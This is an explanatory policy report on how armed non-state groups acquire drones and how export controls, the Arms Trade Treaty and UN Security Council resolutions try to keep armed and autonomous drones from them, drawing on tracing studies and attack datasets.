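# Controls to keep armed drones and autonomous weapons from terrorists and criminals

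## How armed groups obtain drones and where controls act

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armies have flown armed drones for decades, and terrorist groups, insurgents and criminal organisations now fly them too. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) dates the first recorded attack by such a group to 2006, when Hezbollah in Lebanon launched three drones carrying explosives at Israel. Israeli fighter jets shot down all three. The next recorded attack came in 2014. Since then, drones have become an ordinary consumer product, and armed groups on four continents have used them in attacks.

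Governments use export controls, which require a licence before certain drones and parts may leave a country. The Arms Trade Treaty and several UN Security Council resolutions oblige states to keep weapons from certain recipients. Other measures act on the drone in flight. Each control applies at a particular point between the factory and the target, so its chance of working depends on how the group obtained its drone.

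### Terms

Official texts use UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) for the aircraft and UAS (unmanned aircraft system) for the aircraft with its control equipment. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting under the lawful authority of any state, such as Islamic State, Mexican drug cartels, the militias fighting Myanmar's military government, or a single attacker. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes lone extremists and small cells who increasingly try to use shop-bought drones to conduct surveillance, transport weapons and carry out attacks.

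A dual-use item is a product, part, program or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a camera drone, small engine or autopilot. *Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that the best civilian drones and the simplest military ones have become hard to tell apart. This complicates any rule that depends on a technical threshold.

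People often call three different abilities "autonomous" or confuse them with autonomy. In remote piloting, a person steers the drone over a radio link, usually by watching its video. In autonomous navigation, the drone flies by itself to a place a person chose beforehand. In autonomous target selection, software decides after launch which person, vehicle or building to strike. Only the last makes a drone an autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In an intermediate case, a pilot picks the target and software holds the aim over the final stretch. ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* reports growing use of machine vision in the last phase of drone strikes in the Russia–Ukraine war. Such a drone falls outside the definition if a person chose the target.

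### Four supply routes

The broadest survey of the subject is the *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, which sends investigators to war zones to examine recovered weapons and trace them to their sellers. Twenty-one states answered the survey's questionnaire by February 2023. They answered voluntarily, nobody verified their answers, and they reported attempts together with successes, so the figures give only a rough ranking of acquisition routes.

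Eight of the 21 states reported that a state had backed the supply of drones, parts or know-how to an armed group, though only one gave details. Iran is the best-known sponsor. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes it as a generous supplier of higher-end drones to its allies and attributes the attack that killed three US soldiers in Jordan on 28 January 2024 to one of those allies, the Iraqi militia Kataib Hezbollah. In Haugstvedt's data, groups with ties to Iran account for 53.9 percent of all attacks from 2006 to 2023, though Iran did not necessarily supply every drone. Customs checks and rules for shops do little to stop a government that wants the delivery to succeed. The remaining control is the legal duty on states not to make such deliveries, backed by sanctions.

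Purchase is the most common route. Fourteen states reported it, including all three that answered from Europe. Between 2016 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research documented 28 quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) that Iraqi forces had recovered from Islamic State, and traced seven to independent distributors in the Middle East, Central Asia and South-East Asia. Insurgents in Mali seem to buy their drones too, although the evidence is thinner. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites experts who said that insurgents there buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them. The reporters could not establish where the groups had bought them.

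Ten states reported that groups built drones or substantially modified them, and nine of the ten also reported another route, most often buying parts. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research describe one such purchase from December 2014. A west European company that sold till systems to restaurants paid €2,400 for a small turbojet engine, then asked the supplier to send it to an address in the Middle East. The company belonged to a network, with invented directors and staff, that bought goods for Islamic State and had them delivered near a stretch of the Syrian border that the group controlled. The network placed each order with a different supplier, and each order looked unremarkable by itself.

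In Myanmar, drone assembly has spread among armed groups without a single organising network. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a UNIDIR study (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), found that armed groups there have used drones at one of the highest rates in the world since the 2021 coup. It attributes this to widely available commercial components, openly published knowledge, decentralised sharing of that knowledge between groups, and improvised production.

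Capture and diversion came last in the survey. Diversion is the passing of legally made or sold goods to an unauthorised user or use. Five states reported theft or loss from lawful owners, and four reported drones that groups had seized or picked up after security forces lost them in the field. Diversion also happens between sales. Conflict Armament Research traced one of the Islamic State quadcopters to a distributor in the Middle East, which said it had sold the drone to an IT company in Iraq. The IT company denied this, and nobody has shown where in the chain the drone was diverted. The US Treasury had meanwhile sanctioned the distributor as a buyer for Hezbollah, which its chief executive denied. The investigators found no link between that allegation and Islamic State's purchases. The evidence for military-grade drones is weaker still. JISS (2025), an Israeli think tank, mentions reports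 that some groups obtain them through smugglers.

Smuggling can carry goods from any of these routes, and 11 states reported it. A representative of Yemen's government described two border seizures of parts meant for the Houthi movement: 548 wooden propellers in April 2022 and 100 engines in January 2023. Officers found the parts only by searching by hand.

Armed groups can acquire skills separately from hardware, and a licence for goods does not cover a visiting instructor. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. Ukraine rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. UN experts have reported that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches.

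### The scale of use

*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), reports that 469 non-state armed groups had attacked with drones in the preceding five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. States still account for most drone warfare. The index that ASIS International summarises attributes roughly four in five drone strikes recorded since 2018 to the Russia–Ukraine war.

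Armed groups' use of drones has outpaced researchers' expectations most in West Africa. In *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups*, UNIDIR's study of Africa, Figueiredo examined incidents from January 2018 to June 2023 and found groups using mostly commercial quadcopters for reconnaissance and propaganda, with no armed strikes yet. Three months after that period ended, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. In October 2025, Lawfare described this shift from reconnaissance to attack. By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 drone attacks by JNIM, and 235 across four countries including those by the FLA and its predecessors, according to Corey-Boulet and colleagues.

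The most widely circulated worldwide figure for drone attacks by armed groups is less reliable than it appears. International Policy Digest's *The New Arsenal of the Stateless* credits Haugstvedt with a total of 1,107 attacks from 2017 to 2023 and gives a yearly average of 184.5. Dividing the total by the seven years in that period gives about 158; dividing by six gives 184.5. Haugstvedt's own text states neither 1,107 nor 184.5. It reports 1,122 attacks from 2006 through 2023, which is compatible with 1,107 if 15 of them took place before 2017. Of the 1,122, the Houthis carried out 431 and Islamic State 257. Overall, 50.8 percent of the attacks reached their target, defenders intercepted 37.3 percent, and the outcome of the rest is unknown.

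Other counts differ widely because they cover different things. The Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center (GTTAC) uses a narrower definition of terrorism and counts 810 attacks up to 2024. The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 149 attacks in Colombia in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 333. The gap is widest for Mexico. Haugstvedt accepted only incidents with a verifiable date, place and target, and found 22 there in the whole period, whereas *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites 260 cartel attacks in the first half of 2023 alone.

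### What is confirmed about autonomy

Armed groups already have drones that navigate autonomously. One state, which UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research do not name, described how the drones it faced developed after 2015. The early ones were unmodified and radio-controlled. Later models could follow satellite-navigation waypoints, and from 2018 some used internal sensors to fly more than 50 km without a radio link, though people still chose their destinations.

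There is no confirmed case of a non-state actor using a weapon that selects its own targets. No state in the survey reported an armed group having a modified drone with artificial intelligence, but the answers only run to February 2023. In December 2025, JISS still treated AI-enabled targeting by terrorists as a future risk. Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 about what passes from war zones to other armed groups, and concluded that "What has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge." A case could still have gone unnoticed, because a witness to a strike can rarely tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

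States have already killed people with drones that use AI to identify targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks these were probably the first deaths of their kind.

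An older case of possible autonomous attack is disputed. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, in which forces of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord pursued retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. This could describe what the drone was able to do or what it did, and the panel documented no specific strike in that mode or death from one. STM has denied that the drone attacks without an operator's command. The case shows that a weapon with a reported capacity for autonomous attack reached a country under a UN arms embargo, but not that software chose a human target. It is also weak evidence about terrorists or rebels, because the side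 using the drone was fighting for a recognised government.

### One drone from sale to attack

Conflict Armament Research traced one of a pair of quadcopters part of the way to Islamic State. A company in the Middle East bought it in August 2016. Export licensing can act at this step. The exporter needs a licence if the model is on a control list, which uses technical thresholds to define the items that need one, or if an end-use control applies because of who will receive the item or what it is for. The manufacturer's shipping papers described the drones it sent to the company as "digital cameras", which made the shipment harder to monitor. The control at that step is the requirement to declare goods accurately to customs.

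The company sold its drones one at a time to customers who paid cash, and kept no record of names or serial numbers. Ten of the 21 states in the survey require retailers to keep such records. Investigators found no sign that the companies knew where the drone would end up. Its movements between the shop and Iraq are unknown, but it crossed a border on the way, where customs officers might have stopped it.

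The wider record of Islamic State's programme shows what usually happened next. The group had a training centre, a central team of technicians who adapted commercial drones to drop small bombs, and a store that filled requests from the front. The main control on arming drones is secure storage of ammunition and explosives. Two other controls can apply in flight. Remote ID is a radio signal by which a drone broadcasts its identity, its position and the location of its operator or take-off point. Geofencing is software that warns against or blocks flight in mapped areas. The last control is a counter-drone system, which detects and tracks the drone and may disable or destroy it. Iraqi forces eventually recovered the drone in this case, and investigators used its serial number to trace it back to the seller.

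### How to tell whether a control works

A control can succeed in five ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

Denial means the group never gets the item. It is the most valuable result and the hardest to observe, because a drone the group failed to obtain leaves no wreckage and does not appear in datasets. Refused licences and seized shipments are only partial evidence of denial, since the buyer may try again elsewhere.

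Delay means that the item arrives later than it otherwise would have, perhaps after the battle for which the group wanted it.

Added cost is easier to measure, provided prices are known. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report that insurgents in the Sahel fly drones that cost a few hundred dollars. If a control raised the price of such a drone from $500 to $5,000, a group with $30,000 could afford six instead of 60. But ACLED's *The War From the Sky* (2025) describes drones destroying million-dollar helicopters in Myanmar, and a $5,000 drone would still cost far less than such a target. Higher prices reduce the number of attacks a poor group can afford, but may not prevent attacks on the most valuable targets.

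Tracing suppliers succeeds when investigators can name the seller and close the supply channel. Conflict Armament Research traced seven of the 28 quadcopters it investigated to a distributor.

An attack counts as stopped if the drone flew but did not reach its target. Haugstvedt's interception rate is 37.3 percent, up from 21 percent in an earlier version of the data from 2020. Better defences may explain the rise, but so may the choice of targets, since many of the later attacks were aimed at targets in Israel and the Red Sea, where air defences were strong.

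A count of attacks cannot replace these tests, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the controls. JNIM's 187 attacks are consistent with controls that had no effect and with controls that halved the total.

Falling attack counts also mislead. In Haugstvedt's data, 2017 had the most attacks of any year until 2023, almost entirely because Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa. Losing those cities would have reduced its attacks whatever the export rules were. Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) attributes the decline of the resistance's drone fleets to both the army's jammers and supply problems, and the attack total does not separate the two. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* says that terrorist drone use tends to stay stable for long periods and then change in bursts of innovation, so a quiet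 year may precede a jump unrelated to any rule. Totals also depend on how attacks are recorded. ACLED counts several strikes on one place on one day as a single event, and it files a drone strike that forms part of a gun battle under armed clashes. Prices, delivery times, refused licences and serial-number traces are therefore better evidence of how a supply control is working than attack totals are.

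## Export controls on drones and their components

Export licensing works only if the exporter applies for a licence. A shop that sells a drone to a local customer is not exporting it, so the control applies only if somebody later takes the drone across a border, and a smuggler will not apply for a licence. Licensing therefore suits goods that few companies make and that customers order directly from the maker, which is not true of small drones.

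### How a licence decision works

The exporter first classifies the item by finding the entry on the national control list that describes it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list for dual-use goods. Civilian drones have their own entry, 9A012. The exporter then compares the item's specifications with the thresholds in the entry and looks up the destination, since the same drone may need a licence for Russia but not for Canada.

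The next step is to check the buyer and the intended use, even for unlisted items. *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*, from the newsletter chinatechbite (2026), reports that Chinese law requires exporters to get a licence for an unlisted item if they know or should know that someone may use it for terrorism. A 2024 announcement banned such exports outright for drones. Fortune (2024) reported that the new regulations also lifted temporary restrictions on some civilian drones.

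The European Union's rule is narrower. Its main criteria are use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and use in military items that left the EU without permission, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with Conflict Armament Research for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Terrorist use is not among these criteria, although EU sanctions on named terrorist groups apply separately.

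If the sale needs a licence, officials weigh the risks, considering six factors set out by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 countries. One factor is the risk that terrorists will get hold of the item, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Officials can refuse the licence or grant it, sometimes on condition that the recipient government promises not to pass the item on.

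The check on the buyer and intended use matters most for keeping drones from armed groups, and it depends on what the exporter knows. In August 2016, a Middle Eastern company bought two quadcopters. An exporter who checked the company would have found that it was a dealer, but no licence application would have listed the dealer's cash customers, whose names nobody recorded.

### The two international lists

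The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It is not a treaty, and each partner applies it through national law. Category I covers complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and their major subsystems. Partners apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, which means they rarely approve them. Category II includes complete drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload, and each government decides whether to approve their export.

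These thresholds were designed for missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, not for small drones such as a quadcopter that drops a grenade. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper by Tom Karako for the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints an account of how US officials chose them in 1983. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The officials based the 300 km range on the Korean peninsula, the most compact theatre in which they expected such missiles to appear.

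The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its drone entry covers drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural sight if they can stay in the air for an hour or more. It covers those that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour only if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) shows that the US entry for drones used the same endurance and wind tests.

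The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and other goods, but none for drones. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

### Looser thresholds in 2025 and 2026

On 15 September 2025, the US State Department announced that it would review requests to export large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The announcement changed how the United States interprets the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but not the regime's text. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the decision would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 large armed MQ-9 Reaper drones.

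The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its export rules for civilian drones in January 2026 and again, more broadly, on 13 August. The August rule raised the endurance threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the wind test (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm WSGR, most drones with less than three hours' endurance now need a US licence only for export to Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine, provided the buyer and the use raise no concern.

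The rule has exceptions. Drones with a range of 300 km or more remain under missile controls. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that BIS kept stricter controls on short-endurance drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, because a buyer could otherwise get these parts by removing them from a cheap drone. In one respect the rule is also tighter. Some simpler drones that can fly out of the operator's sight now come under the restrictions on military users, so sellers must check customers more carefully in six countries, which include Iraq and Myanmar but not Mali.

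DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) reports that BIS made the change because it found that the knowledge needed to build a drone with more than an hour's endurance had spread worldwide through universities and open-source communities, which made the controls ineffective. BIS had also estimated that its January changes would cut licence applications by only 30 a year, so few sales of that kind can have been going through licensing before.

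China's rules probably matter more to armed groups, because Chinese companies make so many of the world's small drones. New rules took effect on 18 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Drones that can fly out of sight for three hours or more need a licence. Those that can fly for 30 minutes to three hours are on the control list only if they can also handle gusts of 46.3 km/h. Exporters of drones in this second group follow a simplified procedure, in which they file information before each shipment and receive a certificate, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026). The old rules covered every drone that could fly out of sight for an hour, so a two-hour model that can't handle those gusts is no longer on the control list.

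The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) also lists parts:

- autopilots specially designed for drones
- drone engines with more than 16 kW of continuous power, and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust
- radios for listed drones that transmit at 30 dBm (one watt) or more, or that let one ground station control more than ten aircraft.

Dong's (2026) summary of the announcement for the financial news site Wallstreetcn also lists electric motors rated at 3 kW or more and carbon-fibre propeller blades. A ministry spokesperson (2026) explained the relaxation by saying that some once-advanced products are now mass-market goods, a reason similar to the American one.

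### Three drones against the thresholds

The table shows how each rule applies to a drone with the given specifications, regardless of who makes it. The quadcopter has 40 minutes' endurance, an ordinary camera and a range far below 300 km.

| | Small quadcopter | Shahed-type attack drone | MQ-9 Reaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Not covered | Category II | Category I |
| Wassenaar drone entry | Covered only if it passes the sight and wind tests | Above the endurance threshold; also a military item | Above the endurance threshold; also a military item |
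| US rules | No licence for most destinations | Licence | Licence, with review like that for a fighter aircraft |
| Chinese rules | Filing before shipment if it passes the sight and wind tests; otherwise unlisted | Licence | Licence |
| Can an armed group buy it without a licence? | Often | No | No |

Only the quadcopter can be exported without a licence. According to the newsletter chinatechbite, two popular models from the Chinese company DJI, the Mavic 3 Pro and Air 3, generally did not meet China's earlier thresholds for export control. The new rules keep the same tests for drones with less than an hour's endurance, so both models are presumably still off the control list, although it remains illegal to sell one to a known terrorist.

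The Iranian-designed Shahed 136 has a reported range of up to 2,000 km, which puts it in Category II. It can also fly for far more than three hours, since covering that distance in three hours would require an average speed of 667 km/h, which a small propeller drone cannot reach. But a group that gets such drones from Iran does not need an MTCR partner's approval. The risk with the MQ-9 is that a government buyer loses it or passes it on.

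### The dispute over the MTCR

Karako credits the regime with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, but considers it outdated for drones. In the CSIS paper, he argues that American refusals to sell drones encouraged other countries to build their own industries. Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. He adds that China sells drones without the end-user restrictions that the United States attaches. If he is right, an American refusal can lead a government to buy a large drone elsewhere, with fewer obligations to keep it from others.

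*Adapting the Missile Technology Control Regime for Current and Future Challenges*, by Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, defends the MTCR as a cornerstone of efforts to limit the spread of missiles and drones. It proposes reforming the regime by winning more adherents, making its procedures more transparent and strengthening its technical work. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that weaker rules for drones could legitimise weaker rules for missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service.

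The evidence that the regime slowed the spread of large systems mainly concerns missiles and dates from a period when its members had few competitors. For drones, the growth of other suppliers supports Karako's argument. Both sides, however, are arguing about sales to states. If fewer states have large drones, armed groups have fewer to capture or receive, but the benefit is small because most of these groups fly quadcopters.

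### Parts and tracing studies

Export-control thresholds miss many of the parts that armed groups have sought. Islamic State's €2,400 turbojet was probably made for model aircraft, and engines at that price usually produce well under 400 newtons of thrust. The Houthis' smuggled propellers were wooden, but Dong's summary of the Chinese list describes the controlled blades as carbon fibre.

The Houthis' electronics came through a longer supply chain. In 2023 Conflict Armament Research found a Japanese-made component in the wreck of a Shahed 136 in Ukraine. A UN panel had seen the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, the investigators established that the components belonged to one production batch, sent in 2017 to a company in Hong Kong, with an electronics firm in China as the supposed end user. The Hong Kong company was not under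 sanctions at the time. One batch is little evidence about Houthi supplies as a whole, but it links parts in Yemen and Ukraine to the same purchase.

The largest body of tracing evidence concerns Russia. In the Hayes report, Conflict Armament Research examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones recovered in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024. It identified the brand of more than 1,400, and all but 15 came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, and very few appeared to meet an MTCR threshold. Investigators sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about drones and missiles, and the manufacturers often replied that the part had needed no licence when it was sold. One component went from a factory in China to a drone wreck in Ukraine in just over three months.

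Sanctions changed Russia's purchasing. The maker of a Russian satellite-navigation unit stopped buying in Europe after February 2022, and its trade with a company in China grew. Since 2022, a group of Western governments and Japan has kept a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. More than 90 percent of the components in the investigators' sample were on it. But the list is only a guide to where companies should be careful, and many of the goods on it come from countries that do not apply it.

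These findings apply only partly to armed groups. Russia buys for a production line that made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in eight months of 2024, so it needs a steady supply of parts, which shows up in trade records. A group that wants parts for 20 drones can place a few small orders. Thirty-nine governments acting together could not cut Russia off from common chips, so they are unlikely to keep a handful of the same chips from a careful front company. But most armed groups have less money than Russia and no state-run ports or banks, so losing one good supplier may hurt them more. The Russian evidence applies more directly to groups that Iran supplies, because the buyer of the parts is again a state.

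Investigators also traced hundreds of supply chains back to a handful of large distributors. That makes distributors a better place to intervene than factories, which rarely know who buys their parts third-hand. Hayes recommends a new end-use control that would require a licence, even for unlisted goods, when the exporter has reason to suspect a prohibited use. The control would apply first to drone-related items. Hayes accepts that it would not reach parts made outside the participating countries, and doubts that export controls are practical at all for small hobby drones.

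### Computing modules and autonomy

A drone that recognises targets needs a small onboard computer, but recent chip controls focus on much larger machines. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule published in November, deals with data centres and the training of advanced AI models. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU added some advanced computing chips and assemblies to its control list in September. Neither account mentions the small modules sold for robots and drones. Recognising a vehicle in a video takes far less computing power than training a large model, so most of these modules probably fall below the controls' thresholds. Sanctions and end-use controls can still apply to them.

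China's list covers drones with autonomous flight control and navigation, but only if they carry, or are designed to carry, a spraying system of more than 80 litres (previously 20). The concern is chemical and biological agents. Dong also lists software and technology for autonomous navigation and for controlling swarms. These controls concern how a drone flies, and none of the US, Chinese or MTCR drone thresholds described above depends on whether software chooses the target. A purpose-built autonomous weapon still needs a licence because it is a military item.

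In 2018 Philip Chertoff proposed adding autonomous weapons to the Wassenaar lists. This would give participating states a common description of what to license, if they could agree on one. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists. In response, the EU and a growing number of states adopted their own controls on those items. States that support Chertoff's proposal could do the same, though without Russia. China, Iran and Israel do not take part in Wassenaar, so even a unanimous decision would not commit them.

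Software is harder to control because Wassenaar's rules exempt programs already in the public domain, and object-recognition programs are free to download. A new control-list entry could cover a finished weapon such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which already needs a licence as a military drone. But it would not cover a weapon that someone assembles from a shop-bought quadcopter, a small computer and a free program after all three have crossed the border.

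## The Arms Trade Treaty and Security Council resolutions

A buyer who cannot get an export licence in one country can order from another with weaker rules or none. Treaties and UN Security Council resolutions can narrow these gaps in national controls by obliging governments to act. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the Council can bind every UN member if it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. These obligations hinder armed groups only if officials enforce them by refusing sales, searching shipments or prosecuting buyers.

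### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, sets rules for international transfers of conventional arms. Article 2 lists eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Drones have no category of their own, so the treaty covers a drone only if it fits one of these. For the first seven categories, a state's definitions must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms transfers, covered when the treaty took effect.

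An armed MQ-9 Reaper counts as a combat aircraft, because the register's description did not require a pilot on board. A Shahed 136 should fit the missile category, which starts at a range of 25 km. Small attack drones with rotors are harder to classify, because many have a range of less than 25 km and the register treats a rotary-wing aircraft as an attack helicopter only if it has an integrated fire-control and aiming system. A state may choose to cover them anyway. A shop-bought camera drone fits no category.

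Article 4 extends the export rules to parts, but only if the exporter ships them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a complete weapon. A kit for an armed drone could qualify, but the 100 seized engines that were bound for the Houthis probably would not. The treaty does not mention software.

When a company applies to export a weapon covered by the treaty, the government starts with Article 6. It must refuse if the export would break a Chapter VII arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations, or if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise it assesses several risks under Article 7, including the risk that someone could use the weapons to commit or facilitate terrorism, as defined in the terrorism conventions that the state has joined. It considers whether safeguards would reduce the risk, and must refuse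 if an "overriding risk" remains, a phrase the treaty does not define. Article 11 also requires the exporting state to assess the risk of diversion, and requires any party that detects diversion to respond, for example by warning other affected states.

If a government that has lost drones to insurgents asks to buy armed ones, the exporting state would have to weigh that record under the Arms Trade Treaty. It might insist on secure storage and later inspections, but it could still approve the sale. No article of the treaty flatly bans supplies to armed groups, an omission India criticised when it abstained from the 2013 vote to adopt the treaty.

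About 115 states had joined the treaty by 2025. China joined in 2020, but several other important drone makers have not. Russia and Iran never signed, Turkey and Israel signed without ratifying, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Parties must report their arms exports and imports every year, but the share of required reports submitted fell from more than four-fifths for 2015 to roughly two-thirds in the early 2020s. Some parties keep their reports confidential. The treaty can therefore help where a member sells armed drones to a careless government, but it places no duty on Iran, the best-known state sponsor, and does not cover the quadcopter trade.

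### Duties that bind every state

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution requires all UN members to refrain from any active or passive support for people or groups involved in terrorism, including by eliminating the supply of weapons to terrorists. It has no weapon categories or technical thresholds, and it can also cover training.

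The resolution is broad, but it defines neither "terrorist" nor "weapon", so each government decides whom and what it covers. In 2025 the United States designated several Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations, while many other states still treat them as ordinary criminals. A quadcopter is also not a weapon when a shop sells it. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee and its staff assess how states carry out the resolution, but they visit a country only with its consent and cannot punish it.

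In August 2017, weeks after Islamic State lost Mosul, Security Council Resolution 2370 condemned the flow of weapons, drones and drone components to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and associated groups. The mention of components matters because Islamic State had bought many of its drone parts as ordinary commercial goods. But the resolution mostly urges states to act, and adds little to the binding duty the Council imposed in 2001.

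The Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted more detailed advice in December 2023, the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on terrorist use of drones. Governments can use them to write drone laws, assess threats, work with manufacturers and choose countermeasures, and UN staff can draw on them when advising a state. The principles remain non-binding in 2026. States have no separate duty to report on them, so it is hard to tell whether a government changed its rules because of them.

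### Yemen and Libya as tests of enforcement

Arms embargoes are more specific because the Council names the recipient or the territory. The Yemen embargo, which dates from April 2015, requires states to prevent the Houthis from receiving arms, spare parts and other related equipment, as well as military training and technical assistance.

In January 2018 the UN panel of experts on Yemen reported that missile remnants and military drones of Iranian origin had entered the country after the embargo began. It found that Iran had failed to take the measures needed to prevent this. Russia then vetoed a British draft resolution that would have raised the finding. In 2024 the panel described the scale of outside supplies and training for the Houthis as unprecedented.

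The embargo still gives officers legal grounds to seize shipments such as the propellers and engines found at Yemen's border, and seizures can delay production or make it more expensive. The Council's older ban on Iranian arms exports returned in September 2025, after European governments triggered a procedure that restored earlier sanctions. Russia and China, whose support the ban most needs, reject that step as invalid, which weakens the ban.

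Libya has been under an arms embargo since 2011. Besides the disputed Kargu-2, UN investigators found Chinese-made Wing Loong II armed drones flying for Khalifa Haftar's forces and Turkish Bayraktar TB2s flying for the recognised government. In March 2021 the UN panel called the embargo "totally ineffective". The investigators could identify weapons and often their suppliers, but the Security Council imposed no penalty on the supplying states. In both countries the panels traced weapons that the embargo had failed to keep out, mainly because governments were supplying them.

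### Resolution 1540, step by step

Resolution 1540 is the model for several proposals on AI-enabled weapons. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces it partly to fears after the September 11 attacks and partly to private suppliers such as the network of Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who had confessed to nuclear sales that February. Existing treaties had different members and left gaps between them.

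The resolution works in four steps:

1. A state must give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons or their means of delivery.
2. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them.
3. It must control the related materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing its borders and licensing exports.
4. It reports on these measures to a committee made up of all the Council's members.

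The resolution covers some drones as "means of delivery", which it defines as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and are "specially designed for such use". A drone built to spread a nerve agent meets this definition, but a farm drone built to spray pesticide does not, even if a terrorist could fill its tank with the same agent. The resolution would still forbid the terrorist to acquire a chemical weapon. It does not cover a quadcopter carrying a grenade, because a grenade is a conventional weapon.

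The resolution covers some dual-use technology, although Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, concludes that such technology seems to lie outside the whole resolution. Step three covers "related materials", which include equipment and technology on national control lists that could be used to develop or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A listed autopilot might qualify. But there must still be a connection to one of these weapons, and the drone attacks that armed groups usually carry out have no such connection.

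The committee's experts record each state's laws and measures in a standard table. The comprehensive review of 2016 found that 176 states had sent a first report, and by the 2022 review more than 180 of 193 had done so. The reviews also found that states had adopted more of the required measures over time, but that gaps remained, for instance in securing biological materials. These figures count reports and laws, but they do not show how often police enforced a law or whether it stopped anyone from getting a weapon.

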